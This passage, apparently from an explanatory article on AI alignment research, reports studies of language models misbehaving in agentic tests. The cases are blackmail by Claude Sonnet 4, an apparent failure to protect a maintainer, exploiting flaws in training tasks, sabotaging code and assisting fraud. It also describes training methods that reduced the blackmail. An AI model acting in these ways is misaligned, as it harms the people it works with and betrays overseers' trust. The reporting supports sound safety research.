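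The researchers attribute the original misbehaviour to Claude's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations. They think that when Sonnet 4 acted as an agent in a dramatic situation, it drew on what it had learned from older text, including science fiction about dangerous machines. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs also helped, cutting blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent in one experiment, even though presumably few of the stories resembled the tests.

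Järviniemi and colleagues similarly suggest that Mythos 5's training may have carried over well to direct questions about an attack but less well to a long and difficult task. By May 2026, Anthropic had applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every model it had released since Opus 4.5. Mythos 5 came out in June, and if it was trained the same way, that training was not enough to protect the maintainer.

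Kutasov and colleagues had warned of a similar gap. They did not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flaws in its training tasks if those tasks rewarded it. A model can learn from good advice that deceiving people is wrong and still learn from programming problems that finishing is what counts. Kutasov and colleagues also tested only a few situations, mostly with smaller models. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, have since described four more kinds of misconduct by leading models in test scenarios, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

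Kutasov and colleagues also accept that their methods may work less well, or need changes, as models become more capable, although they had seen no evidence of this by May. They do not fully understand why some of the methods worked, so developers cannot yet predict which lessons a model will apply when working alone.
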